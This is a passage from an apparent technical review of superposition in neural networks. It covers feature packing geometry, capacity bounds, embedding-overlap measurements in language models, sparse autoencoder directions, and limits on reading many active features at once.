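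If features are either on or off and no two are ever on together, a network can represent any number of them in two dimensions. It can spread their vectors evenly around a circle, use the bias to cancel the overlap between neighbours, and make the vectors long enough that the active feature's output is still 1. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires unlimited numerical precision. With 1,000 features, the squared length of each vector would be about 51,000, and small rounding errors could ruin the result.

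Negative overlaps start to matter when features occur together, because they can hide an active feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact condition for unit vectors and on/off features. The network can identify every set of up to k active features if, for each vector, the k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of the k−1 most negative ones add up to less than 1. At k = 1, negative overlaps don't count. At k = 20, up to 20 positive and 19 negative overlaps count, so the two-sided condition is the better description.

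### Plateaus and polytopes

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As p fell, the number of dimensions per represented feature also fell, but it held at 1 and then at 1/2 over wide ranges of p. Where it held at 1/2, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Two features per dimension is also Rankin's limit for vectors with no positive overlap, so representing more features would have introduced positive overlaps.

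The shares of individual features also clustered at other fractions. Each fraction corresponded to a small shape, and different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues to each shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Dimensions per feature | Most active features it can always identify |
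|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and −0.809 | 2/5 | 1 |

Small trained networks can also arrange eight features in three dimensions as the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face turned by 45°. Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere.

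The shapes are sensitive to small differences between features. When one of the five features in the pentagon was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite vectors, leaving out the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to their model.

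### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call a feature's share of a dimension its capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum includes j = i, so a vector perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. A zero vector has capacity 0. Each vector in an opposite pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each vector in the pentagon has capacity 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

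The capacities can never add up to more than d. To prove this, let gᵢ be the i-th column of the Gram matrix, let eᵢ be the list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and let P be the projection onto the space that the columns span. Since gᵢ lies in that space,

|wᵢ|² = ⟨eᵢ, gᵢ⟩ = ⟨Peᵢ, gᵢ⟩ ≤ |Peᵢ|·|gᵢ|

Squaring both sides and dividing by |gᵢ|², the denominator of Cᵢ, gives Cᵢ ≤ |Peᵢ|². The right side is the i-th diagonal entry of P. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, which here is the rank of the Gram matrix and is therefore at most d.

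Scherlis and colleagues show that the total reaches d only if the nonzero vectors split into perpendicular groups that each form a tight frame in their own subspace, as the polytopes do. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also derives this structure for networks that use all their capacity and explains why training can settle into it.

The rule limits the total capacity but not the number of features. If N unit vectors form a tight frame, each has capacity d/N, so the total is d however large N is. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, capacity is also the share of a feature's variance that a linear readout along its direction explains. Kerdock's 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions each have a capacity of 1/2,049, so a linear readout explains about 0.05% of the variance. But if 20 features are active with strengths of 1 or −1, the typical readout error is 0.07, and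 a threshold at 0.5 almost always identifies the active ones. The explained share is low because each feature is almost always inactive, so its variance is far smaller than that of the readout errors.

How training divides the capacity depends on the loss. Scherlis and colleagues solved a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + … + v_N x_N², from d combinations of the features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss is

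(K−1)·Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2·Σ_{i≠j}⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Here K is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴, which is higher for rarer features. At K = 3, the loss is twice the squared difference between the Gram matrix and a diagonal matrix of the weights v. The best approximation of rank d keeps the d largest weights and drops the rest, so no features share dimensions. Above 3, misrepresenting a feature adds more to the loss relative to interference, and moderately important features share dimensions. If each feature is active with probability p and its strength when active is spread evenly around zero, K is 1.8/p, so sharing lowers the loss once p is below 0.6. In this model, negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones, and the features that share dimensions form one large group instead of many small polytopes.

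### Ten thousand features

Even very rare features can interfere constantly if there are enough of them. Henighan and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 features and two dimensions. Each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, so an input had ten active features on average. With plenty of training data, the network stored five features in a pentagon and almost ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five had a capacity below 2/5, probably because the other features' small leftover vectors added up in the denominator of the capacity formula.

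In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the number of dimensions while using 10,000 features, all equally common and equally important, with an average of 50 active at once. In low dimensions, training split these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of nearly equal length and one with vectors close to zero. The first group always had more features than there were dimensions, and it grew with the number of dimensions until it included every feature.

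The dimension at which this happens follows from comparing two costs. Let k now be the average number of active features. Dropping every feature costs an amount proportional to k/N per feature, whatever the dimension. If the network represents them all, the mean squared overlap is about 1/d, as for random vectors, and interference has a typical size of about √(k/d). The biases must cancel this noise on nearly all the inactive features, so they have to be larger than the typical noise by a factor of about √(2 ln(N/k)). They reduce the readings of active features by the same amount. Longer vectors can correct for this at one strength but not at every strength. The remaining error per feature is proportional to

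k² ln(N/k) / (dN)

The two penalties are comparable when d is about k ln(N/k), up to a constant factor. The networks that Guo and colleagues trained followed this rule closely.

With N = 10,000 features and k = 50 active at once, k ln(N/k) is 265. Doubling the total number of features raises it to 300, but doubling the number active at once raises it to 461. So in these networks the number active at once matters much more than the total. The calculation does not use the largest overlap between feature vectors, which packing bounds limit. Once all features are represented, the loss falls as 1/d, as an earlier scaling study by Liu and colleagues predicted.

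Guo and colleagues also made some features more common than others. The common features were more likely to be represented and took up more space. Full representation then needed more dimensions, although the loss was lower.

### When features occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tried features that were not independent, including features that always occurred together and features that never did. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless. Features that always occurred together became perpendicular if there was room. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten such features, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, and the overlaps were between the sets. With less room, features that occurred together lay side by side, and with even less, they merged into one direction that represented their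 sum.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 common words as features, each marked as present or absent in passages of Wikipedia text. Interference can help in such data because some words tend to occur together. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so a positive overlap between their vectors adds evidence for Christmas when it is in fact present.

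The clearest example was a group of words about the Beatles. The network barely restored these words when they were the only input, but in real passages it explained more than half of their variance. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reading. In similar passages without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false evidence for it.

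With 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance. This kind of overlap also requires less vector length. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the total squared length for N features is about N, while projecting the data onto its d strongest patterns requires a total of only d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours placing related words together. Words formed clear clusters by meaning in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but adding weight decay in 800 dimensions restored the clusters.

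In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. Below six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and in 12 dimensions it made them all perpendicular. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 vectors can be arranged so that no two overlap positively.

A large overlap between correlated features therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has run out of room. This weakens the case for treating an ε-almost-orthogonal set as the ideal outcome of training.

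### From small networks to language models

These experiments show which arrangement a particular loss favours when the experimenter fixes how common, important and correlated the features are. It is harder to infer the cause of an arrangement from the arrangement itself. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities. Its internal vectors contained a map of the country, even though no two cities were correlated in the training data. The map arose because the calculation required the cities' coordinates, so a circle or a map inside a language model may be unrelated to superposition.

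The amount of training data also affects what a network stores. When Henighan and colleagues used only a few training examples, the examples formed a regular polygon and the feature directions looked disordered. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that networks with two dimensions switched from storing examples to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data.

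The features in a language model are usually unknown, and so are their frequencies and correlations. Prieto and colleagues took their statistics from real text, but a list of words is only a stand-in for the features a model has learned. Even if Guo and colleagues' rule holds for language models with a constant factor of 1, the number of features a model can hold remains very uncertain, because it depends on how many are active at once. In 4,096 dimensions, the rule would allow about 1.8 million equally common, independent features if 500 were active at once, but about 10³⁷ if only 50 were.

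## How close the vectors in trained language models come to the limits

The embedding and unembedding tables are part of a language model's weights, so anyone with the weights can measure their vectors directly. Feature directions are not in the weights, so researchers estimate them, usually with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. For either kind of vector, researchers can measure the average overlap between pairs, the overlap between each vector and its nearest neighbour, or the largest overlap between any two vectors. Packing limits apply to the largest overlap, but most studies measure something else.

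### Token embeddings

Luisto calculated the overlaps between all pairs of token vectors in 13 older language models. In the smallest GPT-2, the overlaps average 0.270, with a standard deviation of 0.054, and half of them lie between 0.23 and 0.30. The mean square overlap is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation, or about 0.076. That is about 59 times the Welch minimum of 0.00128, which random vectors would come close to.

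The last two columns of the table show the mean square overlap and the variance (the squared standard deviation), each multiplied by d. For random vectors, both would be about 1.

| Model | d | Mean overlap | Standard deviation | Mean square × d | Variance × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| T5 small | 512 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| BERT base, cased | 768 | 0.141 | 0.085 | 21 | 5.5 |
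| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 58 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 100 | 2.3 |
| DistilBERT | 768 | 0.528 | 0.102 | 222 | 8.0 |

None of the 13 models does better than random vectors on either measure. In 11 of them, the average overlap contributes more to the mean square than the variation between pairs does.

### The direction that all tokens share

The average overlap between pairs in a large set of unit vectors is almost exactly the squared length of the set's average vector. GPT-2's token vectors have an average overlap of 0.27, so the average of their unit vectors has a length of √0.27, or about 0.52. A typical token vector therefore has an overlap of about 0.52 with the direction of that average.

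Subtracting this average from every vector removes most of the excess. The remainders add up to zero, so the mean square of their inner products cannot exceed the variance of the original overlaps, 0.0029. The remainders' squared lengths average 0.73. If they are all about equally long, rescaling them to length 1 gives a mean square overlap of at most 0.0029/0.73², or 0.0054, which is about four times the Welch minimum instead of 59 times.

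According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that token vectors are spread almost evenly around a centre that has moved away from zero. The researchers who first described the problem in 2019 thought that the vectors occupied a narrow cone.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces the movement to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. Each training step moves the correct token's unembedding vector towards the final state of the residual stream and all other tokens' vectors away from it. The sizes of these moves depend on the predicted probabilities. Under plain gradient descent the moves add up to zero, so the average vector stays where it is. Adam divides each update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam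 enlarges their updates relative to those of common tokens. The moves then no longer cancel, and the whole table of vectors drifts.

To test this, they trained models with 125 million to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens. With standard Adam, the length of the mean vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the token vectors. With a version of Adam that scales all tokens' updates equally, it was 1% to 3%. The modified version gave a slightly lower test loss in eight of nine comparisons. It also raised the correlation between the vectors' overlaps and human judgements of word similarity from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55.

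The shared part does not affect predictions when it is in the unembedding table. Adding the same vector to every row changes every token's score by the same amount, and the formula that turns scores into probabilities depends only on differences between scores.

The vectors still form clusters after centring. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) subtracted the mean from the embedding tables of six models and looked up the five nearest neighbours of 20 words. About half of the neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. A random table of the same shape produced almost no such neighbours. The trained vectors for "run" and "RUN" had an overlap of about 0.5.

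### Two classes of embedding table

Guha surveyed 45 open models and calculated the mean overlap plus two standard deviations for each embedding table. Guha treats pairs above this cutoff as related, like "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and overlaps below it as incidental, and therefore uses the cutoff to estimate ε, the largest overlap allowed between unrelated directions in the model.

The estimate is below 0.1 for 31 models and above 0.2 for the other 14. It reaches 0.999 for Gemma 7B. Nearly all the models above 0.2 use a single table for both embedding and unembedding (tied tables). Guha infers that these models do not use superposition at the embedding level, but leaves the cause of the division open.

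The shared direction offers a simpler explanation for much of it. GPT-2, whose tables are tied, would score 0.38 by the same measure, even though most of its excess overlap disappears when one direction is removed. *Output Embedding Centering* also reports that the shift arises in the unembedding vectors, so a tied table has it too, while a separate embedding table can be largely free of it. This cannot be the full explanation, because a few tied models score below 0.1 and some untied ones score above 0.2.

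Even the tables below 0.1 are less evenly spread than random vectors. Overlaps between random vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the same measure gives 2/√d for them.

| Model | d | Guha's estimate of ε | Same measure for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
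| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

Across the 31 models, the estimate is 1.4 to 4.5 times the random value. Guha noticed that the estimate tends to be lower in models with more dimensions. Random vectors also become more nearly perpendicular as d grows, so this trend does not require the trade-off Guha suggested, in which larger models may give up capacity for more reliable reading. In the Llama 3.1 family, the estimate falls more slowly than the random value, and it rises slightly from 70B to 405B.

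### The estimate of 40 million directions

Guha estimates ε at 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. With that value and d = 4,096, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives about eight directions, and the formula that Guha fitted to random vectors gives 277. Both are far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training arranges the vectors far better than chance would. Guha therefore uses the formula fitted to optimised vectors. Its version with four constants gives 40 million directions, which Guha treats as an upper limit on the number of embeddings, unembeddings and features that the space can hold.

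The comparison with 277 mixes two quantities. The formula for random vectors gives the number that can fit before any pair's overlap exceeds 0.0645. In Llama 2's table, many pairs exceed that cutoff because it is only two standard deviations above the mean. If the overlaps follow a bell curve, roughly 12 million of the 512 million pairs (about 2.3%) exceed it.

On Guha's measure, 32,000 random vectors would score 0.031, less than half the score of Llama 2's table. A trillion random vectors would score the same, because the mean and standard deviation of their overlaps do not depend on the number of vectors, so this measure alone cannot set a limit on that number. A fair comparison would have to use the pairs that overlap most. Among 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.09, well below the overlap of 0.5 between "run" and "RUN" in the trained tables that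 *Kronecker Embeddings* examined.

The figure of 40 million is also well below the maximum at ε = 0.0645. Delsarte and Goethals's construction gives 35 trillion vectors in 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.0625, nearly 900,000 times as many. Guha's simpler formula with one constant gives about 2 billion.

Guha acknowledges that the cutoff is a rule of thumb, that small changes in it alter the result by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that it applies to features. Guha therefore recommends the estimates mainly for comparing models. Even these comparisons can mislead, because the formula gives a *higher* capacity to a table with larger overlaps. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but Llama 2's overlaps extend further from zero, so the formula gives it 8 × 10¹⁵ directions, compared with 44 million for Llama 3.1.

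### Unembedding vectors and the loss of larger models

Guha found that in models with separate embedding and unembedding tables, a token's two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The unembedding vectors affect the model's loss more directly, because their inner products with the final state are the token scores.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlaps between these vectors help explain why larger language models have lower loss. They started with a version of Elhage and colleagues' small network in which some features were more common than others. A penalty on vector length made the network drop rare features, and a reward for keeping lengths near 1 made it store every feature.

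When the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, its loss came from the features it left out and depended on how common they were. When it stored all 10,240 features, the loss fell roughly as 1/d as the number of dimensions, d, rose from 8 to 1,024. The fitted exponents were 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. The loss fell this way because interference grows with the squared overlap between feature vectors, which averages about 1/d. It fell faster only if frequencies dropped very steeply from common to rare features.

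In these networks, the overlaps between the vectors of the more common features were close to the Welch minimum on average, and usually varied less than overlaps between random vectors. Rare features had larger overlaps, sometimes close to 1.

Liu and colleagues measured the unembedding tables of four language model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), treating tokens as the features. No token's vector had a length near zero, so all tokens were represented. The mean square overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but the measurements were too noisy for them to fit a line.

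Luisto's figures for GPT-2 do not follow this pattern. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so both studies measured the same vectors. From GPT-2 to GPT-2 medium, d grows by a third and the mean square overlap rises from 0.076 to 0.098, but the variance falls by 23%, close to the 25% that a 1/d law predicts. The law therefore seems to describe the spread around the shared direction better than it describes the total overlap, at least for these two models. The spread matters more, because the shared part of an unembedding table cannot affect predictions.

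The connection between overlap and loss comes from an approximation. Suppose the final state is a unit vector pointing along the correct token's row. Every other token then has a score equal to the length of its row times its overlap with the correct row. If these scores are much smaller than 1, the loss contains a term proportional to the sum of their squares, and that term falls as 1/d. In GPT-2, rows have an average length of 3.96, so a typical score would be about 1.1, which is too large for the approximation. Subtracting the part that the rows share leaves scores of around 0.2, for which the approximation is more reasonable.

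Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of all four families on four collections of text. They fitted the loss with a term proportional to 1/d^a, plus a constant for each combination of family and collection, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are close to 1, but this is only indirect evidence that overlaps cause the trend. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues expect the layers' contribution to the loss to shrink at a similar rate, so the fit cannot separate it from the effect of overlaps. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the unembedding table, but not that they explain how loss falls throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when width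 or feature statistics change.

In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, found the 1/d law only in networks wide enough to represent every feature. They cite related evidence from a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. In networks below a critical width, the loss stopped falling at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

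If squared overlaps fall as 1/d, interference weakens as a model gets wider, whether or not its vectors are well arranged. Random vectors show the same scaling, so this scaling is not evidence that training packs vectors efficiently.

### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a language model's internal vectors from a small number of parts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the standard design. An encoder takes a vector h and computes a long list of numbers, called latents, and a nonlinear step sets most of them to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining latent by its own direction and adds up the results. Training favours lists that reproduce h accurately with few nonzero latents. Researchers usually treat the decoder directions as estimates of the model's feature directions.

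Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how crowded a set of directions is by taking each direction's largest absolute overlap with any other and averaging the results. The average is about 0.15 for their artificial test set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, which they drew at random and then pushed slightly apart. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, which has 2,304 dimensions. The formula for a typical random vector's nearest neighbour, √(2 ln N / d), gives a similar value of 0.13 for a billion directions in 2,304 dimensions, and 0.09 for 16,384.

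*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The autoencoders' directions overlapped with their nearest neighbours much more than random directions do. Only a small share of these overlaps were extremely high, but some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents that overlapped with a neighbour by more than 0.97.

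Such pairs may occur because the model represents some property along a curve or surface, which the autoencoder covers with many latents pointing in slightly different directions. The autoencoder may also have split one feature into several. Strongly negative overlaps also occur. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents whose encoder directions and decoder directions are both nearly opposite. Latents in the usual design cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to cover both ends of a single axis. Such a pair satisfies the one-sided condition but violates the two-sided condition almost as badly as any pair could.

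Latents with similar directions also tend to be active on similar text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two autoencoders for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The overlap between a latent in the larger autoencoder and its closest match in the smaller one ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99. For pairs that overlapped by more than 0.5, the overlap accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two latents activated. Related features therefore lie close together, as spelling variants do in embedding tables and words from the same topic did in Prieto and colleagues' small networks.

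It is uncertain how much these directions reflect the language model and how much they reflect the autoencoder. Each latent has an encoder direction for reading and a decoder direction for writing, and the two differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that the two overlap by about 0.8 on average in Gemma-2-9B, by only about 0.55 in its early layers, and by much less in Llama-3.1-8B. Overlaps between latents can therefore depend on whether one measures the encoder or the decoder directions.

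Training the same autoencoder again also gives different directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that, for autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia-160M, agreement between training runs fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting points. It still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the directions.

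### The average pair and the worst pair

Random vectors almost reach the limit for the average pair once they far outnumber the dimensions, so a model whose vectors come close to it could still have room for vastly more. An average far above the limit is more informative, because it means that the vectors share a direction or that related vectors form clusters.

Trained language models have far fewer vectors than the limit allows if the tolerance is set by the pair that overlaps most. The vectors for "run" and "RUN" overlap by 0.5, and at that tolerance greedy selection is guaranteed to find more than 10²⁵⁵ vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Setting the tolerance by the near-duplicate directions in autoencoders would allow even more. But these pairs overlap because they are related, so their overlap does not measure how much interference the model can tolerate between unrelated features.

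A more useful test would compare the limits with the largest overlap between *unrelated* vectors, which requires deciding which pairs are unrelated. Guha tries to do this with a cutoff based only on the distribution of overlaps. For features, the test would also require knowing which ones are active together, since that determines how much harm an overlap does.

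## How many features can be read when several are active at once

Packing limits bound the overlap between two directions at a time, but a network usually has many features active at once, and the errors from their overlaps add up in every readout. A space can therefore have room for billions of almost-orthogonal directions and still be unable to keep even a few thousand features readable when many are active at once.

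### The noise in one readout

Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and all feature directions are random. The linear readout of an inactive feature is the sum of its overlaps with the k active ones. Each overlap has mean 0 and mean square 1/d. The overlaps are independent, so their mean squares add, and the readout has a typical error of √(k/d). An active feature's readout is 1 plus a similar error from the other k−1 active features.

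If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces k, so one feature at strength 5 causes as much noise as 25 features at strength 1. Transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it, but *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) points out that this changes signal and noise by the same factor.

With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 0.07. With a million features, the squared errors of the inactive ones add up to about 4,900, compared with 20 for the squared signals, so a linear readout reconstructs the full list of feature values very poorly. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies a feature only when the error exceeds 0.5.

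The noise closely follows a bell curve, which gives these expected numbers per input in 4,096 dimensions:

| Active features k | Typical noise | False detections among a million features | Active features missed | Total features at which one false detection is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.0000004 | almost none | 2.4 trillion |
| 40 | 0.099 | 0.2 | 0.000006 | 4.8 million |
| 60 | 0.121 | 18 | 0.0009 | 55,000 |
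| 100 | 0.156 | 690 | 0.07 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 12,000 | 2.3 | 85 |

With 100 active features, nearly all of them pass the threshold, but so do about 700 inactive ones. False detections outnumber missed features because far more features are inactive than active. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves about four false detections and three missed features.

The last column shows that a space can have far more almost-orthogonal directions than usable features. Greedy selection guarantees at least 7.1 billion directions in this space with overlaps of at most 0.1. But if 100 random features are active at once, we should expect a false detection with only 1,500 features in total. That is fewer than the 4,096 features that perpendicular directions could hold without error, however many were active.

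### A rule for typical inputs

The chance that the noise in one readout exceeds 0.5 is less than exp(−d/(8k)). The expected number of false detections among N features therefore stays below one if

k ≤ d / (8 ln N)

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this allows 37 active at once. Doubling the dimension doubles this number, while going from a million features to a trillion only halves it. Guo and colleagues found a rule of the same form for their trained networks, without the factor of 8, but they compared average losses rather than requiring almost every readout to be right.

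The factor ln N appears because every inactive feature is another chance for a false alarm. If we check only one feature, chosen in advance, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm rate of 1% even with about 190 others active.

Vompa proves a version of the rule that allows for any strengths up to 1. If the directions are random, every readout is within τ of the correct value with probability at least 1−δ, provided that

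d ≥ (2k/τ²) · ln(2N/δ)

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this guarantees that 26 active features out of a million can be read in 4,096 dimensions. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulations for each of many combinations of sizes, with 2 to 24 active features and up to 512 dimensions. Where failures were rare, the bell-curve estimate closely matched the observed failure rate.

### A guarantee for every combination

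The rule describes typical sets of active features. A guarantee for every set has to cover the case where all the errors have the same sign and add up. If no overlap exceeds ε, the error is at most kε, so a threshold of 0.5 always works if kε is below 0.5. When there are many more features than dimensions, ε is at least about 1/√d by the Welch bound, so this argument can't guarantee correct readings for more than about √d/2 active features, or 32 in 4,096 dimensions.

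Random directions are much worse in this respect. The largest overlap among a million of them is about 0.116, which guarantees correct detection for any four active features. Detection fails for some sets of eight. If the eight features that overlap most with a typical feature are active, that feature's readout is about 0.56 even though it is inactive. A typical set of 37 active features is still read correctly.

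Kerdock's 8.4 million vectors have overlaps of at most 1/64, so any 31 features can be read when active together. For the same number of random directions, the rule for typical inputs gives 32. The two results are close only by coincidence in this dimension. In 16,384 dimensions, Kerdock's construction gives 134 million vectors and guarantees that any 63 active features can be read, while the rule for typical inputs allows 109.

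A large overlap rules out only this particular proof, as Shi and colleagues note, and some other linear readout might still work. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that none can do much better. They allow any storage directions and any readout directions, and require every readout to be within τ of the correct value for every set of at most k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. The smallest dimension that makes this possible is at most a constant times

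k² ln N / τ²

and, for fixed τ larger than √(5k³/N), at least a constant times

(k² / ln k) · ln(N/k)

The upper bound comes from random directions whose overlaps are all below τ/k. The proof of the lower bound has four steps:

1. If d is too small, Alon's rank lemma shows that any group of N/(4k+1) features contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other by more than τ/k.
2. Link every such pair. No group of that size is free of links, and a theorem of Turán's then implies that there must be a great many links in total.
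3. Some readout therefore responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating these k features together produces an error larger than τ.

Using a threshold does not remove the limit. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form even if each feature has its own threshold, as long as k is below √N. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help either, because neither changes which of two readouts is larger.

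The k² in this theorem is consistent with the k in the rule for typical inputs, because the theorem covers every set of active features, while the rule allows rare failures. A million features form about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ different sets of 20. In 4,096 dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 fails on only about one set in 2.4 million, but that is still some 10⁹⁵ sets. These failures would barely affect average performance, but they could matter if someone searches for them deliberately. Researchers have proposed superposition as one reason why networks are easy to fool.

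### Stored directions need not be nearly perpendicular

Garg and colleagues also show that linear readout does not require almost-orthogonal storage. A simplified version of their example starts with almost-orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and adds two unit vectors, a and b, that are perpendicular to all of them and to each other. The network stores feature i along cᵢ + 3a and reads it along cᵢ + 3b. Any two storage directions then overlap by about 0.9, and each feature's storage direction overlaps its own readout direction by only 0.1. The readouts are still exactly the same as if the network had used cᵢ for both.

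So only the overlap between one feature's readout direction and another feature's storage direction has to be small. The direction that GPT-2's token vectors share would not, on its own, prevent accurate readout, but the vectors then have to be longer (√10 here instead of 1). Garg and colleagues prove that if all storage and readout vectors must have a length close to 1 and errors must be small, the two directions of each feature nearly coincide and different features are nearly perpendicular.

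### Looking for the whole set of active features

Linear readouts estimate each feature separately, while sparse recovery looks for a small set of features that together account for the vector. Of all the lists of strengths that would produce the vector exactly, a standard method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Levine gives a condition under which this method recovers every set of k active features exactly. The condition is that, for any combination of up to 2k features, the squared length of the stored vector differs from the sum of the squared strengths by no more than about 71% of that sum. The two would be equal if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once d is at least a constant times k ln(N/k).

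The table compares the dimensions required for a million features.

| Readout | Sufficient dimension | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, error below 0.5 for every set, random directions | 16k² ln N | 88,000 | 2.2 million |
| Threshold of 0.5, typical sets, random directions | 8k ln N | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| Sparse recovery, exact for every set, random directions | a constant times k ln(N/k) | 216 × the constant | 921 × the constant |

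Sparse recovery needs fewer dimensions because it can correct for interference. Matching pursuit, one such method, finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts its contribution from the vector, and reads all the features again. Each subtraction also removes the false readings that the feature caused.

A single network layer cannot do this, because it takes fixed inner products and applies a simple nonlinear step to each one. Several layers might be able to. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a sparse recovery method of this kind, but the proof does not establish whether trained models do.

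The usual sparse autoencoder also reads features in one step. Vompa compared it with versions that read repeatedly, using internal vectors from the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the vectors with the standard autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100, while reconstructions from 32 rounds of matching pursuit raised it by 0.041. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the strengths at once, did no better than the standard autoencoder and got worse with more rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong features, which matching pursuit can remove first. The result suggests that one-step readouts miss something the model uses, but it does not show that the model itself reads features in several steps.

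A better method for reading features helps only if the features' directions are known. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features, including in tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the main difficulty is learning the right directions rather than working out which of them are active.

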